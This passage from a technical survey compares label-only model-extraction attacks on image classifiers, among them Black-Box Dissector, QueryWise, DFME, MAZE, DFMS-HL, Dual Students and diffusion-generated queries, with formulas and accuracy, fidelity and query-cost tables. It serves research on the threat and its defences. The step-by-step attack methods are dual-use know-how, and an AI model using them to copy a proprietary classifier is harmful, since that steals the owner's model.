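Hard labels can also make the substitute overfit, meaning it memorises its training images and does worse on new ones. If the target labels a photograph of a bridge "cat", a large substitute trained on only a few thousand labels can learn this answer by memorising details of the photograph that don't help it recognise cats.

To reduce overfitting, *Black-Box Dissector* also trains the substitute on pseudo-labels, which are labels that come from a model in the attacker's hands instead of from the target. The program takes a photograph that the attacker hasn't sent, erases a random rectangle in each of N copies, and averages the substitute's predictions:

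pseudo-label = (q(copy 1) + … + q(copy N)) / N

If the current substitute assigns probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) to three copies of an image with different parts missing, the pseudo-label is their average, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The attacker then trains a new substitute on both the target's labels and the pseudo-labels, which takes no further queries. Once the new substitute's prediction matches a pseudo-label, that pseudo-label stops pushing its confidence up. The pseudo-labels also train the substitute to give the same answer when parts of the image are missing, so it relies less on any one detail.

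The attack used 30,000 ImageNet queries against ResNet-34 targets and a substitute of the same design. In this comparison, each cell gives accuracy and then fidelity, in per cent:

| Target (own accuracy) | Random selection | K-center | Erasing and pseudo-labels, random selection | Erasing and pseudo-labels, K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (91.6) | 74.4 / 75.3 | 74.2 / 75.7 | 80.5 / 82.1 | 79.3 / 80.8 |
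| SVHN, house numbers (96.5) | 84.5 / 85.0 | 80.8 / 81.5 | 91.6 / 92.3 | 90.7 / 91.5 |
| Caltech256 (78.4) | 55.3 / 57.6 | 58.8 / 61.2 | 61.4 / 63.6 | 63.8 / 66.3 |
| CUBS200 (77.1) | 28.0 / 30.0 | 34.6 / 37.7 | 36.3 / 39.1 | 44.4 / 48.5 |

On CIFAR-10, transferability also rose, from 57.9% with random selection to 76.6%. The paper then removed or replaced parts of the method to measure what each contributes to accuracy on CIFAR-10:

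| Version of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.47% |
| No heat-map erasing | 76.12% |
| Random erasing instead of heat-map erasing | 77.11% |
| No pseudo-labels | 79.02% |
| Doubled weight decay instead of pseudo-labels | 80.09% |
| Label smoothing instead of pseudo-labels | 77.46% to 78.22% |
| Full method with doubled weight decay | 81.65% |

Heat-map erasing adds about 4.4 points of accuracy and pseudo-labels about 1.5. Doubling weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping the network's weights small, recovers most of those 1.5 points without pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels to the doubled weight decay raises accuracy from 80.09% to 81.65%. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the named class equally to all the others, lowered accuracy. This suggests that pseudo-labels help partly because they favour some classes over others.

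Other researchers got much worse results with this attack. Jindal and colleagues report an accuracy of only 14.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.0% for random selection. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 queries and measured 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.9% for random selection, and 27.5% on MNIST, compared with 80.6%. The attack did slightly better than random selection on birds, objects and indoor scenes. A substitute trained on so few labels may produce misleading heat maps and pseudo-labels. However, both teams were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

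### Training on photographs the attacker never sent

An attacker with 5,000 queries and a pool of 15,000 images leaves most of the pool unlabelled. Semi-supervised training uses both the labelled and the unlabelled images. Raj and colleagues built such an attack, QueryWise, for medical classifiers that return only labels. It has three models:

1. The attacker sends 5,000 images to the target and trains an ordinary substitute, the anchor, on the labels. The anchor doesn't change after this.
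2. A new network, the student, learns from both the labelled and the unlabelled images. It becomes the final copy.
3. A third network, the teacher, starts as a copy of the anchor and slowly follows the student. After each training step, its weights become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the student's.

On labelled images, the student's loss gives the target's label a weight of 0.6 and the anchor's prediction a weight of 0.4. For example, if the label is the first class and the anchor predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the student is trained toward (0.88, 0.08, 0.04), ignoring a mild temperature of 1.5. On unlabelled images, the student learns equally from the anchor and the teacher, but only where the anchor gives one class a probability above 0.95. The fixed anchor limits how far the student can drift, and the slowly changing teacher passes on what the student has learned since.

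The main target detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images with an accuracy of 90.16%. For queries, the researchers used frames from public ultrasound videos. The table compares the anchor with the student:

| Substitute and query selection | Accuracy, anchor → student | Fidelity, anchor → student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 66.39% → 71.31% | 71.31% → 74.59% |
| ResNet-50, K-center | 71.31% → 72.95% | 68.85% → 80.33% |
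| Inception-v3, random | 69.67% → 70.49% | 71.31% → 72.13% |
| ViT, random | 62.30% → 65.57% | 67.21% → 72.13% |
| DeiT, random | 71.31% → 77.05% | 74.59% → 77.05% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images, so the accuracy gain in the first row would amount to six images. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single result. The unlabelled images may not account for the whole gain, since the student's training also corrects for rare classes. FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, did slightly worse than the ResNet-50 anchor, with 65.57% accuracy and 66.39% fidelity.

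On a classifier that detects COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, accuracy fell from 65.97% to 63.87% while fidelity rose from 70.59% to 71.22%. These figures fit a test set of 476 images, so the student classified ten fewer correctly and agreed with the target on three more, a rise in fidelity too small to mean much. The fall in accuracy came mostly from the COVID-19 cases, of which the student recognised 33% and the anchor 40%.

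With 5,000 random ImageNet images as queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, QueryWise raised the copied model's accuracy from 65.9% to 73.1% and its fidelity from 66.7% to 73.6%. It made no difference on CUBS200, where the anchor was only 14.7% accurate and so couldn't provide useful pseudo-labels.

Jindal and colleagues also trained their ensemble on pseudo-labels after using up their queries. They kept an unlabelled photograph only if all five networks gave it the same class with at least 90% confidence and at most one changed its prediction when the image was flipped, then used the agreed class as a hard label. With label disagreement as the selection rule, the extra training raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 49.9% but lowered it on Caltech256 from 64.8% to 62.6%. They suspect that the networks were confident about only some of the 256 classes, and that the extra training therefore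 reinforced these and made the networks forget others.

Unlabelled photographs can also help before the first query. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained the substitute with contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches a model to recognise altered versions of a photograph as similar to each other and different from other photographs. They then queried the target with the photographs the substitute was most uncertain about. For a classifier trained on STL-10, a set of small object photographs, 4,000 queries gave 81.9% fidelity with the best pretraining method and 41.3% with random selection and no such pretraining. Choosing uncertain photographs can't explain most of the gap, because the same selection rule reached only 42.6% when the substitute was pretrained as a basic autoencoder instead. Zhao and colleagues don't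 limit the attacker to labels, but the pretraining doesn't use the target's answers, so a label-only attacker could pretrain the same way.

### Whether the missing probabilities come back

The substitute's pseudo-labels can help the attacker make better use of the labels the target returned, but they can't reveal how confident the target is. They depend on those labels, the attacker's photographs and pretrained weights, and some random choices, none of which contains that information.

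The substitute's pseudo-labels can also give the wrong similarities between classes. If the target's probabilities for a photograph of a bridge are 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for fox, the pseudo-label might be 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Training on it would teach the student that the bridge looks more like a fox than a dog, even though the pseudo-label's top class matches the target's. Kang and Kim found that a teacher's average probabilities resemble the mistakes of an independently trained network, so some guesses will be right. But the substitute can't learn the target's peculiarities from its own guesses. The experiments with erasing, ensembles and QueryWise measured accuracy and fidelity, but not how close the copy's probabilities came to the target's.

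An attacker can measure some of the missing information by sending more queries. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, builds soft labels from an image's distance to the target's decision boundaries. For each other class, the attacker takes an example of that class and uses bisection to find where the label changes on the line between the two images. A more precise version then moves along the boundary to find a closer point. If rⱼ is the distance for class j and S is the sum of 1/rⱼ over the other classes, the constructed logits are:

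- (1/rⱼ) / S² for each other class j
- 1/S for the top class

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If a photograph of a cat is at distance 2 from the boundary with "dog" and 4 from the boundary with "fox", S is 0.75 and the soft label is 0.49 for "cat", 0.31 for "dog" and 0.20 for "fox". If both distances double, the probabilities become 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. This ranking of the classes comes from the target's own boundaries, unlike the ranking in a pseudo-label.

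The measurements take many queries. With ten classes and twenty queries per bisection, searching along one line from a photograph to each of the other nine classes takes 180 queries, so 30,000 photographs would take 5.4 million. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) reports that an attack with generated images beat the version of Wang's method that needs no real images, while using 500 times fewer queries.

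Even exact distances don't reveal the target's confidence. The logistic regressions with weights (2, −1) and (4, −2) from the earlier example have the same boundary, so this method would build the same soft labels for both, although their probabilities differ.

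## Attacks with synthetic images only

Most of the attacks described so far start from real pictures, whether millions of photographs or ten handwritten digits per class. An attacker who has none can train a network, called the generator, to make the queries. Switching from probabilities to labels mainly changes how the substitute learns when the queries are photographs, but with a generator it also changes how the queries are made, and the standard method no longer works properly.

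In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues first measured how much the choice of real images matters. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, using the probabilities it returned and at most 50,000 different images from other collections. The copy reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same source as CIFAR-10, 66.6% with house numbers, and 37.2% with handwritten digits. With random noise it reached 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Some tasks are much easier to copy. With noise alone, a copy of a house-number classifier reached 84.1%.

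### A contest between two networks

Truong and colleagues called their attack DFME. Kariyappa and colleagues developed MAZE, which works on the same principle, at about the same time. Both train the generator and the substitute against each other, in rounds of two stages:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images. The attacker compares the target's answers with the substitute's and adjusts the generator so that its next images cause more disagreement.
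2. The generator makes new images. The attacker sends them to the target and trains the substitute to match the answers, which reduces the disagreement.

The substitute learns very little from an image on which the two models already agree, so the contest between generator and substitute keeps shifting the queries toward images where the copy is still poor. The generator gets no reward for realism, and the examples that Truong and colleagues show from late in the attack look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

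### Estimating the gradient through the target

The second stage is ordinary training, which needs only the substitute's gradient. In the first stage, the attacker must know how the disagreement changes with the image, which depends partly on how the target's output changes.

The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and querying again. A generator has millions of weights, so testing changes to them would take far too many queries. Kariyappa and colleagues instead estimate the gradient for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10. The attacker can calculate the rest exactly because they own the generator.

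If D(x) is the disagreement on image x, the forward-difference estimate in DFME is

g = (d/m) × (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₘuₘ)

sᵢ = (D(x + εuᵢ) − D(x)) / ε

Here d is the number of values in the image, m is the number of random directions u, and ε is the step size, 0.001 in the experiments. Each sᵢ is the slope of the disagreement in one direction.

In the two-pixel example, the target has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.6. Suppthe substitute has weights (1, −2) and bias 1.7, and the image is (0.1, 0.7). The target's log-odds are 0.1 and the substitute's are 0.4, so the difference between them, D, is 0.3. The true gradient of D is (−1, −1), so lowering either pixel increases D. A step of length 0.001 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes D to 0.2986, which gives a slope of −1.4. The gradient estimate is the number of pixels times the slope times the direction, or 2 × (−1.4) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.68, −2.24).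 A second direction at right angles to the first, (0.8, −0.6), gives (−0.32, 0.24). The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient, (−1, −1).

Computing an exact gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would require measurements along 3,072 directions, but Truong and colleagues used only one. Their estimate is therefore almost at right angles to the true gradient, and it correctly gives only which way the disagreement rises along a random line. This was enough to train the copy, but when they reversed the estimate at random half of the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

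### What the estimate costs

Each image in the first stage takes m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each of the m directions. DFME updates the generator once per round and the substitute five times, with 256 images per update. With one direction, a round takes 512 queries for the generator and 1,280 for the substitute, so 71% of the queries train the substitute. With ten directions, that share falls to 31%.

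Using more directions improved the estimates but didn't reduce the total number of queries. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one or three directions and about 20 million with ten. Truong and colleagues didn't count the queries they used to tune the attack's settings, although the settings seemed to matter in early tests.

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. If the explanation includes the target's gradient, the attacker has less to estimate. *MEGEX* (2021) describes a data-free attack on such services. In the comparison of published attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.), the MEGEX attack reaches 90.4% with 10 million queries and 92.3% with 20 million. DFME reaches 88.1% with 20 million queries on a target of the same accuracy.

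### Choosing the loss and recovering the logits

MAZE measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, where p is the target's class probabilities and q the substitute's. Its gradient, like that of cross-entropy on soft labels, shrinks toward zero as the substitute improves, so the generator's training signal fades when the remaining differences are hardest to find.

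DFME's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits, so its slope for each logit is 1 or −1, however small the difference. Truong and colleagues couldn't prove in general that this keeps the image gradients larger, but they measured larger ones in their experiments. Replacing this loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 76.7%.

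A service usually returns probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an additive constant for each image. DFME takes the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracts the average of those logarithms. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 3, 1 and −1, the log-probabilities are −0.35, −1.35, −3.35 and −5.35. Subtracting their average of −2.60 gives 2.25, 1.25, −0.75 and −2.75.

These values are all 1.75 too low, because the original logits in this invented example average 1.75. In the three real networks that Truong and colleagues checked, the logits averaged almost zero, so the method recovered them with negligible error. A target whose logits don't average near zero would need a different correction. Without the subtraction, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 73.2% accuracy.

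### Why the estimate fails with labels

In the two-pixel example, the step in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the target's probability of class 1 from 0.52498 to 0.52508. An attacker who sees five decimals can measure this change, but an attacker who sees only labels gets a 1 both times, because the target's boundary is 0.045 away from the image, 45 times the length of the step. For this attacker, the target's part of the estimate is therefore zero.

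A longer step would change the label more often, but the attacker could not tell from the new label how steeply the target's confidence was changing at the original image.

The substitute's part of the gradient remains. If the attacker treats the label 1 as fixed and uses cross-entropy, this gradient is (−0.40, 0.80), whereas the models actually diverge in the direction (−1, −1). Jacobian-based augmentation follows the same gradient toward the substitute's boundary. This can still produce useful queries, but it ignores the target's behavior. The attacker can calculate the gradient without sending extra images, so the queries DFME uses to estimate it are wasted.

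Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, ran DFME on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. The substitute reached 56.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.4% with a loss that penalizes it unless the correct class outscores the others by a set margin. The substitute's part of the gradient probably explains why accuracy didn't fall to chance.

### Balancing the classes

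DFMS-HL, the attack in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trains its generator on two objectives that don't require a gradient through the target, instead of searching for images on which the target and the clone disagree.

The first is to make images that resemble a reference collection. In the strictest version, the collection is 50,000 program-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these drawings from the generator's images, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for drawings.

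The second aim is to cover all the classes evenly. The attacker averages the substitute's probabilities over a batch to get a share αⱼ for each class, and trains the generator to minimise

α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + αₖ log αₖ

For three classes with shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the sum is −0.61, and for equal shares it reaches its minimum of −1.10. The attacker would ideally balance the target's predictions but can't compute their gradient, so it uses the substitute's gradient instead. As the substitute improves, balancing its predictions comes closer to balancing the target's.

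Class balance matters more with hard labels because each one gives only a single class. If the generator never produces an image that the target classifies as a deer, the substitute's training data contains no deer labels, whereas soft labels for other animals would at least include small probabilities for "deer". In tests on CIFAR-10, the balance term raised the substitute's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

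### Measuring distance to the boundary

ZSDB3 is the version of Wang's boundary-distance method for attackers without real images. It avoids the problem because an image's distance to the boundary changes even when its label doesn't. In the two-pixel example, the small step increases the distance by about 0.0002.

Searching for these distances takes many queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* reports that ZSDB3 used 4 billion queries to produce a CIFAR-10 copy with 50.2% accuracy. DFMS-HL used 8 million queries to produce a copy with 85.9% accuracy, from a target about as accurate as ZSDB3's.

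### Training two substitutes

Dual Students, an attack by Beetham and colleagues, also uses a generator to find images on which two models disagree, but both models are substitutes that the attacker owns and trains on the target's answers. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient of the disagreement exactly, whether the target returns soft or hard labels.

The triangle inequality links the new contest to the old one. If S₁ and S₂ are the substitutes' outputs and T is the target's,

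|S₁ − S₂| ≤ |S₁ − T| + |S₂ − T|

Suppose the substitutes give "cat" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40. They differ by 0.30, so whatever the target's probability is, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.15 or more. But agreement between the substitutes doesn't guarantee that they match the target. If both give 0.90 and the target gives 0.10, the generator isn't rewarded for producing that image again, because the substitutes agree.

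Even so, Dual Students' gradients on generated images were closer to the true ones than DFME's estimates were, whether the victim returned labels or probabilities. Dual Students also needs no queries to update the generator, while DFME spends two of every seven queries on this. With probabilities, Dual Students reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6.4 million queries, while DFME needed 11.6 million. DisGUIDE, another 2023 attack, also uses the disagreement between two substitutes to guide its generator.

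### Accuracy with and without probabilities

The table below gives the accuracy of copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers and the number of queries in millions. The figures for DFME with labels and for Dual Students come from Beetham and colleagues. Those for MAZE, DisGUIDE and ES Attack, which also uses generated images, come from the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues.

| Attack | Target's own accuracy | Full probabilities | Labels only |
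|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 92.3% | 89.9% (30) | – |
| DFME | 95.5% | 88.1% (20) | 68.4% (20) |
| ES Attack | 91.9% | 80.8% (unknown) | 69.6% (unknown) |
| ZSDB3 | 93.7% | – | 50.2% (4,000) |
| DFMS | 95.6% | 91.2% (20) | 84.5% (8) |
| Dual Students | 95.5% | 91.3% (20) | 78.7% (20) |
| DisGUIDE | 95.5% | 94.0% (20) | 87.9% (8) |

Every attack with results for both soft and hard labels did worse with hard labels, by amounts ranging from about 6 points for DisGUIDE to 20 for DFME. The two attacks with the smallest drops also used fewer queries in their hard-label runs than in their soft-label runs, so the missing probabilities may explain only part of the difference.

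Some of these numbers have proved hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues got only 45.6% from their own version of MAZE. Beetham and colleagues ran DFMS on their target and got 88.5% with probabilities and 79.6% with labels, 3 to 5 points below the published figures. Continuing the label-only run with a second substitute for another million queries raised the label-only result to 85.1%. Going by the published figures, Dual Students has no advantage over DFMS with probabilities and does worse with labels. It seems most useful for improving a copy that another method has already trained.

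Beetham and colleagues also ran DFME and Dual Students on other tasks, with 20 million queries for the two CIFAR targets and 2 million for the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Target (own accuracy) | DFME, probabilities | DFME, labels | Dual Students, probabilities | Dual Students, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.7) | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| House numbers (96.2) | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
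| Traffic signs (97.2) | 96.4 | 85.7 | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (93.8) | 85.2 | 48.9 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (95.5) | 88.1 | 68.4 | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (78.0) | 26.5 | 6.9 | 45.3 | 9.8 |

An attacker hardly needs the probabilities on digits and house numbers, but both attacks nearly fail without them on CIFAR-100. Neither attack has a loss term that spreads the queries over the classes, and the generator of Dual Students covered the 100 classes unevenly. The accuracy of DFMS, which has such a term, fell only from 44.9% to 35.8% in the same comparison.

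### Adversarial examples from the copies

The output channel had an even larger effect on transferability. Beetham and colleagues made adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 copies with projected gradient descent and let each pixel change by at most 3/255 of its range. The table gives the share that fooled the target:

| Copy | Any wrong class, probabilities | Any wrong class, labels | Chosen class, probabilities | Chosen class, labels |
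|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% | 31.5% |
| DFMS | 82.0% | 72.4% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Dual Students | 91.0% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 33.4% |

For comparison, the researchers trained an independent network on the target's own training images, without using the target's answers. Adversarial examples made with this network fooled the target 55.0% of the time, or 28.3% when aiming for a chosen class. DFME with probabilities did far better, although its copy was trained only on synthetic images. DFME with labels did about as well as the independent network, so 20 million labels gave the attacker little more than the training images would have.

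### What millions of queries cost

At the prices Orekondy and colleagues found, one to two dollars per thousand queries, DFME's 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Shafran and colleagues estimate that paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. By their figures, DFME saves money only if the service charges less than $0.00012 per query. For ES Attack, Oliynyk and colleagues cite its developers' estimate of $360,000 at Amazon's prices.

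The comparison assumes that the attacker could collect the images for free. Truong and colleagues instead consider a classifier that is valuable because its training data are rare. An attacker who has no images to label cannot use a labelling service. Queries also cost almost nothing if the owner has installed the model on a device that the attacker can buy.

### Using a ready-made image generator

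Attackers can also get images from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, usually one that matches a written prompt. Anyone can download or rent a trained diffusion model, so the attacker doesn't have to query the target to train a generator.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 images for each task with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, using prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. They shrank the images to the target's input size and first trained the substitute on them without querying the target. They then sent the target a small selection, evenly divided among the classes, and continued training the substitute on the target's answers.

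With 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier of 93.9% accuracy, they compared their attack with five earlier ones:

| Attack | Full probabilities | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| DFME | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| ZSDB3 | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| DFMS-HL | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| DisGUIDE | 13.4% | 12.6% |
| Diffusion images | 88.8% | 81.5% |

The earlier attacks could not have succeeded under these conditions. DFME uses 1,792 queries per round and normally runs for about 11,000 rounds, so 5,000 queries cover fewer than three. The comparison is fairer at 500,000 queries, where Shi and colleagues report that the earlier attacks still performed much worse.

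The substitute already had 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any queries to the target. Making 5,000 queries added less than one point when the target returned only labels, and about eight points when it returned probabilities. Almost all the accuracy of the label-only copy thus came from the image generator. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper's text elsewhere gives 87% for 5,000 queries.

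The size of the gap between the channels is also doubtful. On ImageSquawk, a small subset of ImageNet, the attack used only 30 queries and reached 83.6% with probabilities and 73.6% with labels. Thirty soft labels are unlikely to account for a ten-point difference by themselves, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. The effect of the target's answers is clearer on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 queries raised the copy from 45.5% to 60.5% with labels and 72.3% with probabilities.

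High accuracy with generated images did not bring high transferability. With 150,000 labels on CIFAR-10, 66.8% of the adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent fooled the target at a maximum change of 8/255. DFME with probabilities had reached 83.6% at 3/255, though against a different target. Shi and colleagues found that the success rate rose during the first five passes of the initial training and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. A copy that learns what cats and ships look like from a public generator doesn't necessarily learn the target's decision boundary between them.

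### The label-only attack of Oliynyk and colleagues

Oliynyk and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion, but their attacker sees only labels and trains the substitute only on generated images and the labels the target returns for them. The prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they asked for swans, owls, woodpeckers and other kinds. "Airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight, while "plane" produced more variety. They used negative prompts to exclude common faults such as extra limbs.

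The target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.6% accuracy, and the substitute was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With 10,000 randomly selected queries, the substitute reached 73.7% accuracy. Selecting the queries by active learning raised accuracy to 78.5%, with 78.6% fidelity. Doubling the number of queries added less than half a percentage point.

These results are close to those of Dual Students with labels and took 2,000 times fewer queries, but they are well below the results with real photographs. The same kind of substitute reached 84.8% with 10,000 queries randomly selected from the photographs in CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, and 92.0% with 10,000 randomly selected from the target's training images.

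An attacker who has only generated images may not notice that the copy does worse on real photographs. The copy made with 10,000 random queries had an accuracy of 95.1% and a fidelity of 92.4% on held-out generated images, but both were about 73% on real photographs, because the generated images were easier to classify.

### Whether such attacks are data-free

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues call an attack data-free if the substitute trains only on artificial images, and they count their own Stable Diffusion attack as data-free. By that definition, every attack in this section is data-free except the versions that add real photographs. Beetham and colleagues are stricter and argue that DFMS-HL is not data-free because it uses drawings of triangles and circles.

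This objection seems too strong for the drawings, which a short program can produce without any knowledge of the target's task. It is stronger against the other versions of DFMS-HL, whose generators imitate real photographs. When the generator imitated photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10, the label-only copy reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 84.5% with the drawings. For a CIFAR-100 target, replacing the drawings with CIFAR-10 photographs raised the copy's accuracy from 43.6% to 72.8%.

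Diffusion models rely on photographs even more heavily, because their training sets are huge public collections of captioned pictures. The attacker benefits from these pictures without having to gather any. The attacker also needs the names of the target's classes to write the prompts. Dual Students can work without knowing even the number of classes, because it adds an output to the substitute whenever the target returns a new label. It still reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 when the target returned only labels.

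Attacks with synthetic images can also rely on photographs through a substitute that was pretrained on them. When Oliynyk and colleagues replaced their ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, with a smaller network trained from scratch, fidelity after 10,000 randomly selected generated images fell from 73.4% to 43.5%. The networks also differ in design, but the gap suggests that pretraining contributed much of the higher fidelity.

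Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker's knowledge of the data matters more than the strategy for choosing queries, and that an attacker without this knowledge needs more queries. The results with generated images fit this view. Kariyappa and colleagues found that 100 real examples reduced the number of queries MAZE needed by a factor of 2 to 24. A diffusion model provides this knowledge for everyday objects, which is why a few thousand queries can replace millions.

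A general image generator may be much less useful for attacking a classifier of rare medical scans or factory defects, where few public pictures exist. Shi and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR and subsets of ImageNet, whose classes any general image generator can depict well. Attacks that train a generator against the substitute model don't depend on public pictures, but their main results are on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, and Beetham and colleagues say that such attacks scale poorly to more valuable targets.

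## How much accuracy and fidelity the label-only attacker loses

An attacker who queries with real photographs can often train a decent substitute from labels alone, but it is usually worse than one trained on probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues list six papers that tried both, and in all six the probabilities produced the better substitute. The loss ranges from almost nothing to two-thirds of the substitute's accuracy. To measure it fairly, an experimenter has to keep the target, the query images and the substitute the same and change only whether the target returns labels or probabilities.

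### Between a full answer and a label

Orekondy and colleagues also tested answers that contain more than a label but less than the full probabilities. They attacked their Caltech256 classifier, which has 256 classes, with up to 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a fraction of what it reached with full probabilities:

| What the target returns | Fraction of the accuracy |
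|---|---|
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |
| The five highest probabilities | 0.96 |
| The two highest probabilities | 0.91 |
| The label only | 0.76 to 0.84 |

When they kept only the highest probabilities, they set the others to zero and did not rescale the rest. If the remaining probabilities add up to s, the cross-entropy is lowest when the substitute's probabilities equal the remaining ones divided by s. The absolute differences between these values and the target's full answer add up to

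2(1 − s)

With a label, only one class remains, so s = p₁. For the photograph of a bridge with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the label trains the substitute toward (1, 0, 0), a gap of 1.2. The top two probabilities train it toward (0.53, 0.47, 0), a gap of 0.5.

A few probabilities are therefore enough if they add up to nearly 1. Rounding to two decimals turns every probability below 0.005 into zero, yet the copy lost only 1% of its accuracy. Very small probabilities added little to the copy's accuracy in this attack, although Hinton and colleagues showed that a student model can learn from them about classes it has never seen.

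Jagielski and colleagues found an even smaller effect with 1,000 classes. Their target was an ImageNet classifier pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs. They trained two substitute designs on 10% and on all of the ImageNet training images, and compared using all of the target's probabilities with using only the top five. Accuracy and fidelity differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in these four comparisons, and using only the top five gave slightly better results in three. Both scores consider each model's five highest-ranked classes instead of only the first. The queries showed objects that the target had learned to recognise, so its top five probabilities probably added up to nearly 1. Jagielski and colleagues did not test the target's labels alone.

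### The number of classes

Atli and colleagues compared full probabilities with labels on all five of their pretrained targets, using ImageNet queries:

| Target (classes) | Target's own accuracy | Copy, probabilities | Copy, labels | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256) | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| CUBS200 (200) | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
| Traffic signs (43) | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
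| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Diabetic5 (5) | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

Atli and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the number of classes, because a label reveals comparatively less when there are many. The two tasks with the most classes did lose the most. But the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 17.5 percentage points with ten classes, and the copy of the traffic-sign classifier lost 0.8 points with 43. They describe the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, which does not match their figures.

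The absolute scores in this test also need caution. With probabilities, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 71.1%, compared with 88.2% in their main experiment, and they do not explain the difference. The comparison of published attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues lists the 88.2% beside the 53.6% for labels, which doubles the apparent loss to 34.6 points. For Caltech256, the copy kept 61% of the original classifier's accuracy, while Orekondy and colleagues' copies kept 76% to 84% with the same network design and source of photographs, so details of the training must matter too.

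*HODA* better tests the effect of the number of classes. It runs the same attacks on a CIFAR-10 and a CIFAR-100 classifier, both ResNet-18s, with 50,000 queries each and a substitute of the same design.

| Target (own accuracy) | Queries | Accuracy, probabilities → labels | Fidelity, probabilities → labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.4%) | Original Jacobian steps | 41.0% → 34.6% | 41.2% → 34.9% |
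| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian steps to random classes | 43.3% → 34.4% | 43.6% → 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 79.9% → 66.9% | 81.4% → 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 78.9% → 71.3% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (76.4%) | Original Jacobian steps | 16.4% → 8.6% | 16.9% → 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Jacobian steps to random classes | 18.8% → 8.1% | 19.1% → 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 51.1% → 23.2% | 54.6% → 24.7% |
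| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 60.4% → 32.9% | 64.9% → 34.6% |

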